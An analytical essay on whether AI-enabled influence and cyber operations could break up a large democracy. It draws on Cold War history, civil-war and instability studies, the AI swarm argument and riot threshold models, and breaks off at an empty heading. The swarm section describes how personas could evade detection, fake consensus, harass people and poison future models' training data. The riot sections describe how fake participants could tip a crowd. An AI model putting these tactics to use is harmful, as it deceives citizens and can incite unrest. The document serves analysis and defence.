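# Could AI-enabled cyber and influence operations destabilise a large democracy from within?

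## What it would mean to destabilise a large state from outside

Foreign destabilisation is an attempt by one state to weaken another state's government from within, by means short of invasion. States have tried it for centuries with money, rumours, forged letters and planted newspaper stories, and more recently through computer networks. Generative AI (software that produces text, images, sound and video on request) has revived the worry that a rival could use influence campaigns and cyberattacks to push a large democracy, such as the United States or India, into civil unrest or break-up without fighting a war.

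In its strong form, the claim is that a rival can make a large state collapse from inside without using military force. The government loses control of part of the country, or its police, courts and army stop answering to a single authority. The Russian political scientist Igor Panarin, a former KGB analyst, believed this had happened to the Soviet Union. In *InfoWar and Authority* (1998), he wrote that it had suffered "complete defeat by the US in the information sphere" despite its military superiority, and had broken down as a result.

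In a milder version, the state survives but its democracy is damaged. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case in which AI-run accounts spread doubt about election commissions, courts and statistics offices until the public will accept "emergency" measures such as a postponed election. Even weaker claims involve only more hostility between parties, a disputed election result, or some nights of rioting in one city. These are much easier to believe, and any of them can be true while the strong claim is false, since a country can have angry voters for decades without losing territory.

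Smaller states offer some precedent for the strong form. When the CIA and Britain's MI6 set out to bring about a coup in Iran in 1953, the CIA planted articles and cartoons in Iranian newspapers to discredit the prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh. It used similar tactics a year later in Guatemala, according to *What's Old Is New Again* (2022), a history of Cold War disinformation based on declassified archives. But in both countries the press campaign supported a coup carried out by people on the spot, while the strong claim about AI is that cyber and influence operations could destabilise a state without such people.

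### The terms

A cyber operation is an action through computer networks to spy on, disrupt or damage a target. The CyberPeace Institute's *Cyberoperation* adds that a state, or a group working for one, does this for political or military ends. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group, is a current example. The Washington Times (2026) reported that US agencies had found its hackers inside communications, energy, transport and water networks in the continental United States and on Guam, and judged that they were preparing for disruptive attacks in a crisis. A wider definition in *cyberspace operations (CO)*, from the US standards agency NIST, covers any use of cyber capabilities to achieve objectives "in or through cyberspace", which is broad enough to include a network of fake accounts.

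An influence operation is a coordinated attempt to change opinion or behaviour while hiding who is behind it or what they want. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian company, ran one around the 2016 US election, with staff posing as Americans on Twitter. Disinformation is a narrower term that means false or misleading content someone spreads on purpose. In July 1983, for example, the KGB placed a story in an Indian newspaper, the *Patriot*, claiming that American experiments had created AIDS. An influence operation can also use true material. Oleg Kalugin, a KGB officer who worked in New York under cover as a radio correspondent, later said that Soviet propaganda exaggerated American racism, but that he had also seen "blatant discrimination" there.

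Affective polarization means dislike and distrust of people who support the other political side. An example is a parent who would mind a daughter marrying a supporter of the other party, even if the two families agree about taxes. Civil unrest is protest, rioting or political violence large enough to disturb public order, as in the Los Angeles riots of 1965.

Political fragmentation is a state's loss of effective authority over some of its territory or institutions, up to secession or civil war. The Polity IV Project's *Dataset Users' Manual*, the guide to a long-running dataset on political regimes, defines territorial fragmentation as a separate authority running a substantial part of a country's land and population where the central government has no effective power, as in Chechnya between 1996 and 1999. The definition excludes self-government that both sides have agreed to. Fragmentation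 is slight below ten percent of the territory, moderate up to 25 percent and serious up to 50 percent. If the government lacks effective authority over half or more of its territory, the manual classifies the country as being in "state failure".

A state can be stable even when its government is unpopular. The *Codebook Constellations of State Fragility 2.0*, which accompanies a dataset on weak states, separates a state's authority from its legitimacy and its capacity. It defines authority as the state's demonstrated ability to manage the use of violence on its territory, which a government can keep in full even if half the country despises it.

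### Five steps from a message to a broken state

A campaign that begins with fake accounts or a hacked network and ends with a broken state has to complete five steps.

1. Exposure. Real people in the target country see the content, or feel the effects of a cyberattack. Fake accounts that talk only to each other have not got this far.
2. Changed belief or emotion. Some of those people come to think or feel something that they otherwise would not have.
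3. Mobilisation. Some of them act on it, for instance by joining a protest or a riot.
4. Sustained unrest. The disorder lasts for weeks or months, spreads beyond the place where it began and outlasts the first response of the police.
5. Loss of state authority. The government can no longer enforce its decisions in part of the country, or parts of the state stop obeying it.

The chance of the whole is the product of the chances of the parts, each taken on the assumption that the campaign has completed the steps before it:

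P(collapse) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

If each of the five steps had an even chance of succeeding, the chance of all five succeeding would be 1 in 32, or about 3 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, and nothing suggests that the later steps are that likely to succeed. Still, the calculation shows how a campaign can do very well in the early steps and remain far from destabilising a state.

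The chain is a simplification, and it can mislead in both directions. A long power cut might bring people onto the streets without any persuasion. People who are already furious need only a time and a place, without any change of belief. Politicians at home may also pick up a foreign story and spread it much further than its makers could. These possibilities make the later steps more likely than a strict reading of the chain suggests.

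A campaign is responsible only for what would not have happened without it. After the Los Angeles riots of 1965, KGB chairman Yuri Andropov approved operations to exploit race relations in black communities in other American cities. Anyone who only matched KGB activity to riots would find a connection and could easily conclude that the operations caused the unrest, even though the unrest came first.

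The early steps can happen without leading to the later ones. After Barack Obama's re-election in 2012, more than 500,000 people signed online petitions asking for their states to leave the Union, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Misery Loves U.S. Company*. They had seen the petitions, were angry and acted, though only with a few clicks. No unrest followed, and the federal government lost no authority anywhere.

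So each kind of evidence, whether from a laboratory experiment or a war, supports no conclusion beyond the step it measures. A view count is evidence of exposure. A shift in survey answers is evidence about belief, but it doesn't show whether anyone would act on it. *Measuring the Effects of Influence Operations* (Bateman, Hickok and colleagues, 2021) draws similar distinctions and summarises 82 studies that compared exposed people with unexposed ones. Years of exposure to newspapers, radio or television could shift votes. Several studies also found more political violence, but in places that already had conflict or unrest, which are easier targets than a stable democracy.

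### Soviet active measures

The Soviet Union made the best-documented attempt to destabilise a large democracy from outside. Its officials called the work "active measures". *Russian Meddling in the United States*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, includes disinformation, forgeries, front groups, agents of influence and even assassinations under this term. According to *What's Old Is New Again*, the Kremlin wanted to destabilise American society and disrupt relations between the United States and its allies.

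The Soviet Union put substantial resources into active measures. Service A, the KGB department responsible for them, had about 80 officers at headquarters by 1985, and in 1982 Andropov made such work a duty of every Soviet foreign intelligence officer, of whom there were some 15,000. A conservative American estimate put the cost in 1980 at $3 billion. The operations mostly tried to inflame existing disputes. Ladislav Bittman, a disinformation officer from the Soviet bloc who defected to the United States, said he never built a "big lie" out of nothing, because people were unlikely to believe it. He looked for existing divisions, of which race was the obvious one in the United States.

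In July 1984 the KGB's Washington station posted letters to the Olympic committees of African and Asian countries, a few weeks before the Los Angeles Games, which the Soviet Union was boycotting. The letters claimed to be from the Ku Klux Klan, the American white supremacist group, and threatened to lynch or shoot athletes who came. US intelligence quickly recognised them as fake. The CIA's *Alleged KKK Death Threats to Third World Olympic Athletes* (1984), a memo of 17 July, when analysts knew of letters to eleven countries, gives the reasons. The English had mistakes that no native speaker would make, such as a hyphen between "Ku" and "Klux". The sender knew the committees' correct addresses, in some cases including the post office box. None of the pro-Soviet African and Asian countries already boycotting the Games had received a threat.

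Three weeks later the US Attorney General and the director of the FBI publicly blamed the KGB and said it had targeted 20 countries (Barbash, 1984, *U.S. Ties 'Klan' Olympic Hate Mail to KGB*). The operation got attention, since the committees read the letters and the press wrote about them. It may well have frightened people, but it did not change what they did, and no athlete withdrew.

Some plans called for violence. In July 1971 KGB headquarters told its New York station to set off a bomb in a black neighbourhood, preferably at a black college, and then to make anonymous calls blaming the Jewish Defense League, a militant Jewish group. The available records do not show whether anyone carried out this operation, codenamed PANDORA.

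*What's Old Is New Again* concludes that the Soviet campaign only magnified divisions that Americans already had. In *Belated Success*, Gentry, a retired US Army officer, argues instead that the campaign's effect came after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and points to later changes in American politics such as the rise of a strong left wing in the Democratic Party. This is very hard to test because the changes came decades after the operations and have plenty of domestic causes. But a slow effect on attitudes is at least possible, and the failure of a particular forgery does not rule it out.

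### Panarin's forecast

In the same 1998 text that explained the Soviet collapse, Panarin wrote that a psychological crisis could break up the United States "within the next 10 years", citing as evidence school shootings, air and car accidents, and the scandals around President Clinton. *First we take Bismarck*, in Maclean's, quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s summary of his later forecast that mass immigration, economic decline and moral degradation would set off a civil war, and that the country would split into six pieces around the end of June 2010. On his map, as described in History News Network's *Serious prediction by Russian*, Alaska went to Russia, California and its neighbours went to China, and the north-east joined the European Union.

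Russia's Foreign Ministry invited foreign reporters to hear Panarin lecture at its Diplomatic Academy in March 2009, where he spoke of a "high probability" of US collapse by 2010, according to an Associated Press report carried by 6abc. Alexei Malashenko of the Carnegie Moscow Center told the agency that he could not imagine how the United States could ever fall apart. The summer of 2010 passed without a collapse. Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, predicted a US civil war for 2023, according to Cyprus Mail's *Star rising in Kremlin, Russia's Medvedev predicts war in West* (2022), and that did not happen either.

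These failures are limited evidence. Panarin's causes in 2008 were mostly domestic, so his forecast was not a clean test of what a foreign campaign can do. Large states also sometimes break up. Eleven American states tried to secede in 1860 and 1861, and it took four years of war and more than 600,000 deaths to bring them back. In 1970, the Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik asked whether the Soviet Union would survive until 1984. The question looked eccentric at the time, but the country dissolved in 1991, only seven years after the date he gave.

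In both of those break-ups, the parts that left already had their own governments. American states had legislatures and militias. Article 72 of the Soviet constitution gave the republics a formal right to secede, which they used as their legal pretext in 1991, according to The Moscow Times. Panarin attributes the Soviet collapse to defeat in the information sphere, overlooking these institutions and legal powers. A foreign campaign aiming at the same result would need to win over governors, legislators or generals, or find a substitute for them.

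### What AI adds in principle

Writing propaganda in bulk used to take a lot of work. In November 1960 Kalugin and other KGB officers in New York typed hundreds of racist letters to African diplomats at the United Nations. A language model, a program that learns to write from vast amounts of text, can produce as many letters in minutes and word each one differently. Schroeder and colleagues cite research in which people rated AI-written falsehoods as more human-like than falsehoods written by people.

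Translation is now nearly free too. The KGB's AIDS story took about four years to spread from one Indian newspaper to major media in 80 countries and 30 languages. A model can translate a story into 30 languages in an afternoon, though it cannot make editors print it. A model would also have corrected the bad grammar and stray hyphen in the Olympic letters, but it would not have hidden other clues, such as the choice of countries.

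Image and video tools can give a fake account a face that belongs to no real person, or show a politician making a speech that never took place. The bigger change may be that AI personas can hold conversations, whereas older networks of fake accounts mostly repeated prepared messages. An AI persona can reply, remember what someone told it last week and adjust its tone. One operator could in theory run thousands of them day and night while testing which wording works best. Researchers call a coordinated group of such personas an AI swarm, which is more complex than a person managing a dozen accounts with a chatbot's help. The components exist, but according to *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper on the risks for Africa, nobody has yet shown that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use.

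AI also speeds up hacking, because models can search code for flaws faster than human specialists can. Known flaws already matter, and the first advice in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's alert about Volt Typhoon, *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, is to patch systems that face the internet. Chinese groups also hide their work by routing it through hijacked home and office equipment, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026). One such network infected more than 200,000 devices. Finding flaws faster also helps defenders, provided they install the fixes before somebody else uses the flaws.

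Most of these abilities affect what people see and believe, or can be used to disrupt services. The case that they could mobilise people is more speculative. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that, under the right conditions, AI personas may be able to work at the edges of social networks, where protest movements often begin.

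## Cross-national studies of how states break down

Civil wars and state collapses are rare, so political scientists pool the records of many countries over many decades and look for what the affected countries had in common shortly beforehand. The main studies mostly cover the years before social media, and none measures AI. But they give an idea of how far a foreign campaign would have to push a country like the United States or India before it resembled the states that have broken down.

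### Poverty, weak states and rough terrain

*Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (Fearon and Laitin, 2002) examined 161 countries between 1945 and 1999 and counted 122 civil wars. To qualify, a conflict had to be between an organised group and the state and kill at least 1,000 people, an average of at least 100 a year.

Civil wars were much more likely to start in poorer countries. A country at the 10th percentile of income per head had a 17.7 percent chance of a civil war starting within a decade, with everything else at its median value. The chance was 10.7 percent at the median income and below 1 percent at the 90th percentile. Only two of the wars began in the West, excluding colonial wars such as the French one in Algeria.

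Fearon and Laitin think income matters mainly because it reflects the quality of a state's police, army and local administration. Most of these wars were fought by small, lightly armed bands, which survive where the government cannot find them. Mountains help them hide, and a country that was half mountainous had a 12.4 percent risk of civil war over a decade, about double that of a flat one. Large populations also help rebels hide, so size alone does not protect a country. The risk rose from 6 percent in a country of 1.4 million people to 14.7 percent in one of 56 million.

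Ethnic and religious diversity made no clear difference to whether war began once the two researchers allowed for income. Neither did inequality, a lack of democracy, or state discrimination against minority languages and religions. The researchers accept that rebels have grievances, but grievances are so common that they don't help identify the countries where war begins.

This counts against the strong claim about influence operations, most of which work by feeding grievances. If almost every country already has enough angry people for a rebellion, a campaign that angers more people adds little to the risk while the police remain effective. But Fearon and Laitin point out that a guerrilla war needs only a small number of people with intense grievances. A foreign power would therefore need to recruit only a few people, though they would still need weapons and somewhere to hide.

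The study's evidence on foreign help is more limited, because nobody can observe before a war how much support the rebels could get. Fearon and Laitin used the number of civil wars in neighbouring countries as a rough proxy and found no clear effect. Foreign support for governments was easier to trace. Rulers of France's former colonies in sub-Saharan Africa could count on French troops until the late 1980s. Before 1990, these countries had 0.4 new wars per hundred country-years (a country-year is one country in one year), compared with 2.3 in the rest of the region.

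### A forecasting model built on institutions

*A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, by Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, describes an attempt to predict instability two years ahead. The researchers worked for the Political Instability Task Force, a research group that the CIA funds. Their definition of instability covers civil war, genocide, a sharp turn from democracy to autocracy, the collapse of central authority, and the contested break-up of a state.

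They matched each of 117 outbreaks between 1955 and 2003 with three countries from the same region that had stayed stable around the same year, much as medical researchers compare heart patients with similar healthy people. They then looked for differences two years before the outbreak. Dozens of candidates, including ethnic diversity and oil exports, added nothing useful. Four variables remained:

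- the type of regime, in five categories from full autocracy to full democracy;
- infant mortality, relative to the world average;
- major armed conflict in at least four bordering states;
- state-led discrimination against a minority.

With these, the model sorted about 80 percent of cases correctly. The type of regime mattered most, and the most dangerous type was a partial democracy with factionalism. "Partial" means that elections choose the leader but are not fully free and fair, or that political participation is not fully open and well established. "Factionalism" means that rival blocs compete for narrow interests and refuse to compromise. The odds of instability in such a country were about 37 times those in a full autocracy. The odds in full democracies did not differ reliably from those in full autocracies.

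An odds ratio of 37 multiplies very small baseline odds, so it does not by itself mean that disaster is likely. Goldstone and colleagues also tested forecasts for each year from 1995 to 2004, using only earlier data and counting the riskiest fifth of countries as predicted cases.

| Forecast | Instability followed | Country stayed stable |
|---|---:|---:|
| Riskiest fifth | 18 | 233 |
| All others | 3 | 992 |

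Of 21 outbreaks of instability, 18 occurred in countries that the model had ranked in the riskiest fifth. But only about 7 percent of the countries in that fifth became unstable in the year of the forecast.

The political scientist James Vreeland objected that the factionalism score partly reflects violence that has already begun, in which case the model would be using conflict to predict conflict. Goldstone and colleagues responded by adding separate measures of protest and violence, and the effect of regime type hardly changed. In *The Future is a Moving Target*, Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) found a problem that is harder to dismiss. The model's accuracy peaked in the decade on which Goldstone and colleagues had tested it and was relatively poor afterwards. The Arab uprisings, which broke out in autocracies, explained only part of the decline. Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues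 concluded that the causes of instability change over time, so a low score on the old risk factors is less reassuring than it looks.

Propaganda could more plausibly affect factionalism than the other three variables, such as infant mortality. But Goldstone and colleagues interpret factionalism as a relationship among political elites. Voters may dislike each other intensely while their leaders still pass budgets and accept election results. To move a country into the dangerous category, a foreign campaign would have to change how party leaders behave, and the country's institutions would also have to weaken.

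Even an outbreak falls far short of the break-up of a state. India and the United Kingdom both appear in the study's list of episodes, and both survived. India appears three times, and its latest episode began in 1983 and was still ongoing when the list ended. The United Kingdom appears for the conflict in Northern Ireland.

### Income and the survival of democracy

A democracy can also end while the state stays intact. In *What Makes Democracies Endure?*, Adam Przeworski and colleagues followed 135 countries between 1950 and 1990 and observed 40 changes from democracy to dictatorship. They concluded that democracies last longest when they are affluent, with economic growth, moderate inflation, declining inequality, parliamentary government and a favourable international climate.

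Later work by the same group suggested that democracies above a certain income do not fall. The richest that had fallen by then was Argentina, where the army took power in 1976. According to the Wilson Center's *Is Populism Really a Problem for Democracy?*, Argentina's income per head was then about $13,600 in 2018 prices, and four richer democracies have failed this century: Russia (2004), Venezuela (2008), Thailand (2014) and Turkey (2016). Turkey's income was almost twice Argentina's.

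How much this weakens the theory that wealth protects democracy depends partly on whether oil wealth is counted. When the political scientist Jason Brownlee excluded it in Good Authority's *Why Turkey’s authoritarian descent shakes up democratic theory* (2016), Turkey's was the only recent breakdown reviewed that exceeded the Argentine income level. *Why Democracies Survive*, using evidence from 1920 to 2019, still finds that high levels of development protect multiparty politics. Wealth seems to lower the risk of breakdown a great deal but not remove it.

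Domestic actors carried out these breakdowns. Elected presidents dismantled the checks on their own power in Turkey and Venezuela, and the army removed an elected government in Thailand. Treisman (2021), in *Is democracy in danger?*, classified breakdowns using three datasets, two of which go back to the 1800s. Coups accounted for 23 to 51 percent of breakdowns, depending on the dataset, and leaders already in office for 39 to 76 percent. Civil war accounted for 1 percent at most. Foreign invasion accounted for 8 to 10 percent in the two longer datasets, mostly during the world wars.

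These categories record who took power and can hide foreign encouragement. Goldstone and colleagues list the 1953 coup in Iran simply as a change of regime, with no mention of the CIA or MI6. So the lack of a column for foreign influence is not evidence that it never mattered.

Public opinion may matter too. Treisman describes a study by Claassen (2020) that combined answers to 52 survey questions from many countries. A lasting one-standard-deviation fall in support for democracy, about the size of Nicaragua's between 1996 and 2004, was associated with a long-term drop of 8 to 12 percentage points on an index of liberal democracy. Treisman doubts that such shifts explain the recent troubles of established democracies. But if Claassen is right, a campaign that slowly wore down support for democracy could do serious damage to democratic institutions even if it caused no riots.

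### Is the United States in the danger zone?

Barbara Walter, a political scientist who served on the same task force, argued in *How Civil Wars Start* (2022) that the United States had moved towards the conditions that precede civil war. Her case relies on two warning signs: a regime between democracy and autocracy, and parties that organise around race, religion or ethnicity. The Polity project, which scores regimes from −10 to +10, lowered the United States from 10 in 2015 to 5 at the end of 2020, just inside the range between democracy and autocracy. Walter also saw danger in groups that feel they are losing status, and described social media as an accelerant.

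Walter has put the annual risk of civil war at just under 4 percent for a country with both warning signs. If nothing changed for ten years, the total risk would be roughly one in three.

The base-rate objection to this figure is that it comes mostly from countries very unlike the United States. Fearon and Laitin estimated a rich country's risk of civil war at under 1 percent over a whole decade. Treisman, writing for Good Authority, estimated the chance of American democracy breaking down at less than 1 in 3,000 a year as of 2016. He based this on income, growth, political history and the regimes of neighbouring countries. The same method put the risk 78 times higher for Germany in 1932 and 203 times higher for Chile in 1972. Treisman again called the American risk extremely low in *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (2023). His estimates are for the end of democracy, which is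 a different event from civil war, but they show how much the estimated risk depends on which countries one compares.

The measures may also not suit a rich federation. Goldstone and colleagues classed all members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, as full democracies, so their model had little data on wealthy countries with damaged institutions. The United States has only two land neighbours and could hardly qualify for the variable on bordering wars. Polity's score describes national government and leaves out the fifty states, which have their own courts, police and election officials. The score also returned to 8 in 2021, a large change for a measure meant to capture slow decay.

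State governments in a federal system can block a president who overreaches, but they would also give a secession movement a ready-made administration.

Newer data support Walter's view of the direction in which the United States is moving. The *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) from the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish-based project that rates political systems, removed the United States from its list of liberal democracies for the first time in over 50 years. Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026) attributes the decline to the growth of presidential power, and notes that V-Dem still classes the country as an electoral democracy with free and fair elections. *Democracy's Troubles Should Be No Surprise* (2026) argues that the risk to American democracy would have been clear from older, more historical theories. Rau and Stokes (2024), in *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in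 the twenty-first century*, found that unequal democracies were more likely to erode, which may help explain why wealth alone has not protected the United States.

Political violence has also become more prominent. A gunman killed Melissa Hortman, a leading Democrat in Minnesota's legislature, in June 2025, and another killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk that September. The US Capitol Police investigated nearly 15,000 threats and other worrying communications or acts aimed at Congress in 2025, up from about 9,500 the year before. These are serious signs, but the datasets' definition of civil war requires sustained fighting between the state and an organised opponent, with at least 100 deaths a year on average.

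India has come closer to that level without losing a state. Violence between the Meitei and Kuki-Zo communities in Manipur, in the north-east, killed more than 250 people after May 2023. In February 2025 the central government took direct control of Manipur. It could do so because its army and officials still obeyed it.

### Online disinformation and protest in 125 countries

*A Comparative Study of Online Disinformation and Offline Protests* (2021), from the University of Turku in Finland, measures disinformation, which the studies above do not. It covers 125 countries between 2000 and 2019 and counts protests against the state or its policies with at least 50 participants. Its five ratings of disinformation come from V-Dem and cover disinformation by a country's own government, its parties and foreign governments.

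In simplified form, the statistical model is

log(expected protests) = country baseline + year baseline + b₁ × disinformation + b₂ × polarization + other factors

The baselines account for unmeasured reasons why some countries and years have more protests than others. A positive b₁ means that protests are more frequent where the disinformation rating is higher. The model also makes special allowance for zeros because about a third of the country-years had no protests.

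Across all 125 countries, higher ratings for disinformation by domestic and foreign governments went with fewer protests. But in 26 countries of the European Economic Area (the EU and a few neighbours), foreign disinformation and disinformation aimed at domestic audiences went with more protests. Polarization went with more protests in both groups.

The study then split each group at its median level of polarization. In Europe, the link between foreign disinformation and protest appeared in the more polarized half, as one might expect if disinformation works by aggravating existing divisions. In the worldwide sample, the link appeared in the less polarized half and reversed in the more polarized half, so no single account of polarization's role fits both samples.

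The direction of these results is also in doubt. On V-Dem's original scales, higher numbers mean less disinformation, and the study does not mention reversing them. If it used them unchanged, the European result would mean that more foreign disinformation went with fewer protests, and the worldwide result would also reverse.

Even if the signs were settled, the association would not show that disinformation causes protests. Protests may come first and attract disinformation, from a government trying to discredit them or a foreign one trying to exploit them. An economic crisis could also produce both. The protest counts come from news reports, which tend to miss small or short events, and the dataset leaves out the United States. Studies that follow a sudden change in internet access within one country can better separate cause from coincidence. A protest of 50 people is also evidence of mobilisation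 rather than state breakdown, and most protests of that size disperse without further consequence.

### How large states have split

The Soviet Union is the obvious example of a large state that broke up, and Goldstone and colleagues list it as a contested dissolution lasting from August to December 1991. It began with a failed coup by Soviet officials. On 1 December, more than 90 percent of voters in Ukraine backed independence. A week later the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus, who each already headed a government, declared that the union no longer existed.

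Outsiders played some part in the background. The United States had been in an arms race with the Soviet Union for decades and had funded radio stations that broadcast to Soviet citizens. But in the final months the US government was not trying to break the country up. President George H. W. Bush warned Ukrainians against "suicidal nationalism" in Kyiv on 1 August 1991. This is hard to reconcile with Panarin's account of an American victory in the information sphere.

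Secession movements in rich democracies have not succeeded, even with elected leaders, large parties and wide support. Quebec came closest in its 1995 referendum, when 50.6 percent voted against sovereignty and 49.4 percent in favour, a gap of about 54,000 votes. Scotland voted to stay in the United Kingdom in 2014 by 55 percent to 45. Foreign leaders took sides, mostly openly. The French president Charles de Gaulle called for a "free Quebec" in Montreal in 1967, and Barack Obama said in 2014 that he hoped the United Kingdom would stay united.

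A covert campaign could probably matter most in a vote as close as Quebec's, where changing the minds of fewer than 30,000 people would have reversed the result. But the province had debated independence for decades, and a vote for independence would have led next to a negotiation between two working governments.

Catalonia's government held an independence referendum on 1 October 2017 in defiance of Spain's constitutional court, and its parliament declared independence on 27 October. The Spanish government imposed direct rule the same day, the regional police followed its orders, and no foreign government recognised the new state. Spanish judges later investigated contacts between Russians and associates of the Catalan leader, Carles Puigdemont. Those contacts, whatever they amounted to, did not give Catalonia control of its territory.

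In 1971 India helped to split Pakistan, a large state. East Pakistan's main party had won a national election, but the military government refused to hand over power and its army began killing civilians. India armed and trained Bengali rebels, then sent in its own army, which forced the Pakistani troops there to surrender in less than two weeks. East Pakistan became Bangladesh. Foreign accounts have promoted independence for Texas and California, but those campaigns lacked the popular elected leadership and the neighbour willing to fight that East Pakistan had.

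## Theory and simulation of how AI could turn division into unrest

The cross-national studies do not measure AI, so the argument that AI changes the odds of unrest depends on theory and, more recently, on simulations in which AI agents (programs that use a language model to choose their own actions) represent citizens. Schroeder and colleagues published the fullest version of the theory, an argument about AI swarms, in *Science* in January 2026.

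### The AI swarm argument

Schroeder and colleagues separate documented trends from projections. The documented trends include language models shifting deep-seated beliefs in laboratory settings, and deepfakes (fabricated video or audio of real people) circulating in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. They call the harms that swarms might do to democracy "conditional claims" and say these harms are more likely where platforms reward engagement more than authenticity.

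The rest of the argument builds on persistent personas. The projection is that if they stayed in a community for years, they might slowly change its language, symbols and sense of identity.

To get into a community, a swarm would map who follows whom, pick out the groups most open to its message and imitate their slang and beliefs. Platforms usually catch fake networks because the accounts behave alike, such as by posting the same text within the same minute. Personas with different faces, writing styles and active hours could avoid that pattern. Tools for mapping networks exist, but Schroeder and colleagues do not describe a swarm that has used them this way.

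Once inside, the personas could create a false consensus. Suppose that accounts in a parenting group, a church group and a football forum all start to doubt the same vote count. Someone who reads all three may conclude that most people share the doubt, because people judge what is normal partly by what their peers seem to think. But if one operator runs all the accounts, their posts are no more evidence than a single opinion. Simple bot networks already fake agreement by copying messages. Faking it convincingly, with different voices that appear to come from both political sides, is a projection.

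A swarm could also test its messages continuously, showing different versions to different people and spreading whichever got the best response. Schroeder and colleagues imagine millions of such tests, but each one needs an audience. If 1 percent of viewers share one version of a post and 1.1 percent share another, an operator needs about 160,000 viewers per version to tell which is better by the usual statistical standards. If the better version doubles the rate to 2 percent, about 2,300 viewers per version are enough. Testing is therefore fast only for a campaign that already reaches many people or happens to find a big improvement. It also improves whatever the operator can measure, usually clicks and shares.

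Harassment can work without persuading anyone. Thousands of personas could send abuse to a politician, journalist or academic and adjust it to the target's replies. The target may leave public life before investigators can show that the anger was fake. Schroeder and colleagues give no example of a swarm doing this.

They are firmer about "LLM grooming", filling the web with text so that future language models learn from it. They think the pro-Kremlin Pravda network is already doing this, because it repeats articles across hundreds of websites that are awkward to use and have few human visitors. The articles are probably meant for the software that collects training text for AI models. This pattern is good evidence of what the operators are attempting, but it does not show how much any model's answers have changed.

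Schroeder and colleagues give only a few sentences to mobilisation, the step that matters most for unrest. They do not explain how a persona at the edge of a social network would get someone to join a crowd in person.

### Granovetter's threshold model

An older theory of riots could fill part of this gap. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) assumed that each person in a crowd has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. Thresholds vary with what people hope to gain and how much they fear arrest, which becomes less likely as the crowd grows.

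In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and the riot grows until all 100 have joined.

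If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first rioter still breaks a window, but nobody joins in because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. Only one person riots, although the crowd is almost identical to the one in which everybody rioted.

The general rule is

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

Here r(t) is the share of the crowd rioting at time t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower. The riot stops growing when the two sides are equal. In the changed crowd it stops at 1 percent, because only one person in 100 has a threshold of 1 or lower.

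The same thing can happen with a more realistic mix of people. Granovetter modelled 100 people with an average threshold of 25, most of them close to the average, and varied only the spread of their thresholds. As the standard deviation rose towards 12.2, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six. Just beyond 12.2, it jumped to nearly 100. A campaign that made some people more radical and others more cautious could therefore set off a riot without changing the average, and a survey of average opinion would miss the change.

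The model also shows how fake participants could spread a riot. In the crowd where the riot stopped at one person, suppose people wrongly believe that one more person has joined. The two people with threshold 2 now act, then the person with threshold 3, and soon all 100 are rioting, though no one has become angrier. People may also give more weight to friends than to strangers. A man who will join once half the crowd has would stay out if 48 of 100 people were rioting. But if 15 of his 20 friends there are among the rioters and each friend counts double, he sees the equivalent of 63 rioters in a crowd of 120, or 52.5 percent, and joins. A fake persona he regarded as a friend might carry the same extra weight, at least until he reached the square and saw that the friend wasn't there.

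The theory therefore supports the fear that a small push could matter, but the same arithmetic makes the result very hard to control. An operator would have to know almost exactly who is in the crowd and what each person's threshold is. Granovetter imagined crowds of 100 gathering at random in a city whose population had the original even spread of thresholds. About 37 percent of those crowds would contain nobody willing to start. In another 14 percent, one person would start but nobody would have a threshold of 1. By chance alone, about half the crowds would therefore produce no riot or a single rioter. Adding friendships to the original crowd also often stopped the riot from spreading, and the most common result fell from 100 rioters to one.

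Unpredictability is less of an obstacle to an attacker who can try repeatedly and doesn't care where the riot happens. If each gathering has a 10 percent chance of becoming a large riot, ten gatherings give a 65 percent chance of at least one. AI makes the messages for each attempt cheaper to produce, but the attacker still needs people to gather.

There is also a dispute about how fragile crowds really are. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, pointed out that Granovetter's people never act on impulse or lose their nerve. They replaced the fixed rule with a probability of taking part:

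p = 1 / (1 + e^(0.2 × (T − L)))

T is the person's threshold and L is the percentage already taking part. Someone with a threshold of 2 who sees one rioter in a crowd of 100 now has a 45 percent chance of joining, so the missing person with threshold 1 matters much less. Macy and Evtushenko simulated crowds with an average threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2. Under the fixed rule, almost everyone rioted in a quarter of the crowds, and riots failed to get going in the rest. With some randomness, almost everyone ended up rioting, within about 25 rounds in crowds of 100 and within ten in crowds of 1,000.

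If this is closer to real behaviour, a single agitator adds little to a large crowd that is already eager, because somebody will start anyway. An attacker would do better to raise the general level of anger, which has more predictable results but takes far more persuasion. In some less eager crowds, the outcome became unpredictable again because a few impulsive people could sometimes get everyone else to join in.

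Neither study measured thresholds in a real crowd. The models also leave out police reinforcements, and they stop once the crowd has decided. They describe mobilisation in one place, whereas the 1965 riot in Watts, Los Angeles, consisted of more than 1,850 separate incidents over five days, according to a study that Granovetter cites. Even then, the government did not lose its authority over the city.

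### Simulations with AI agents

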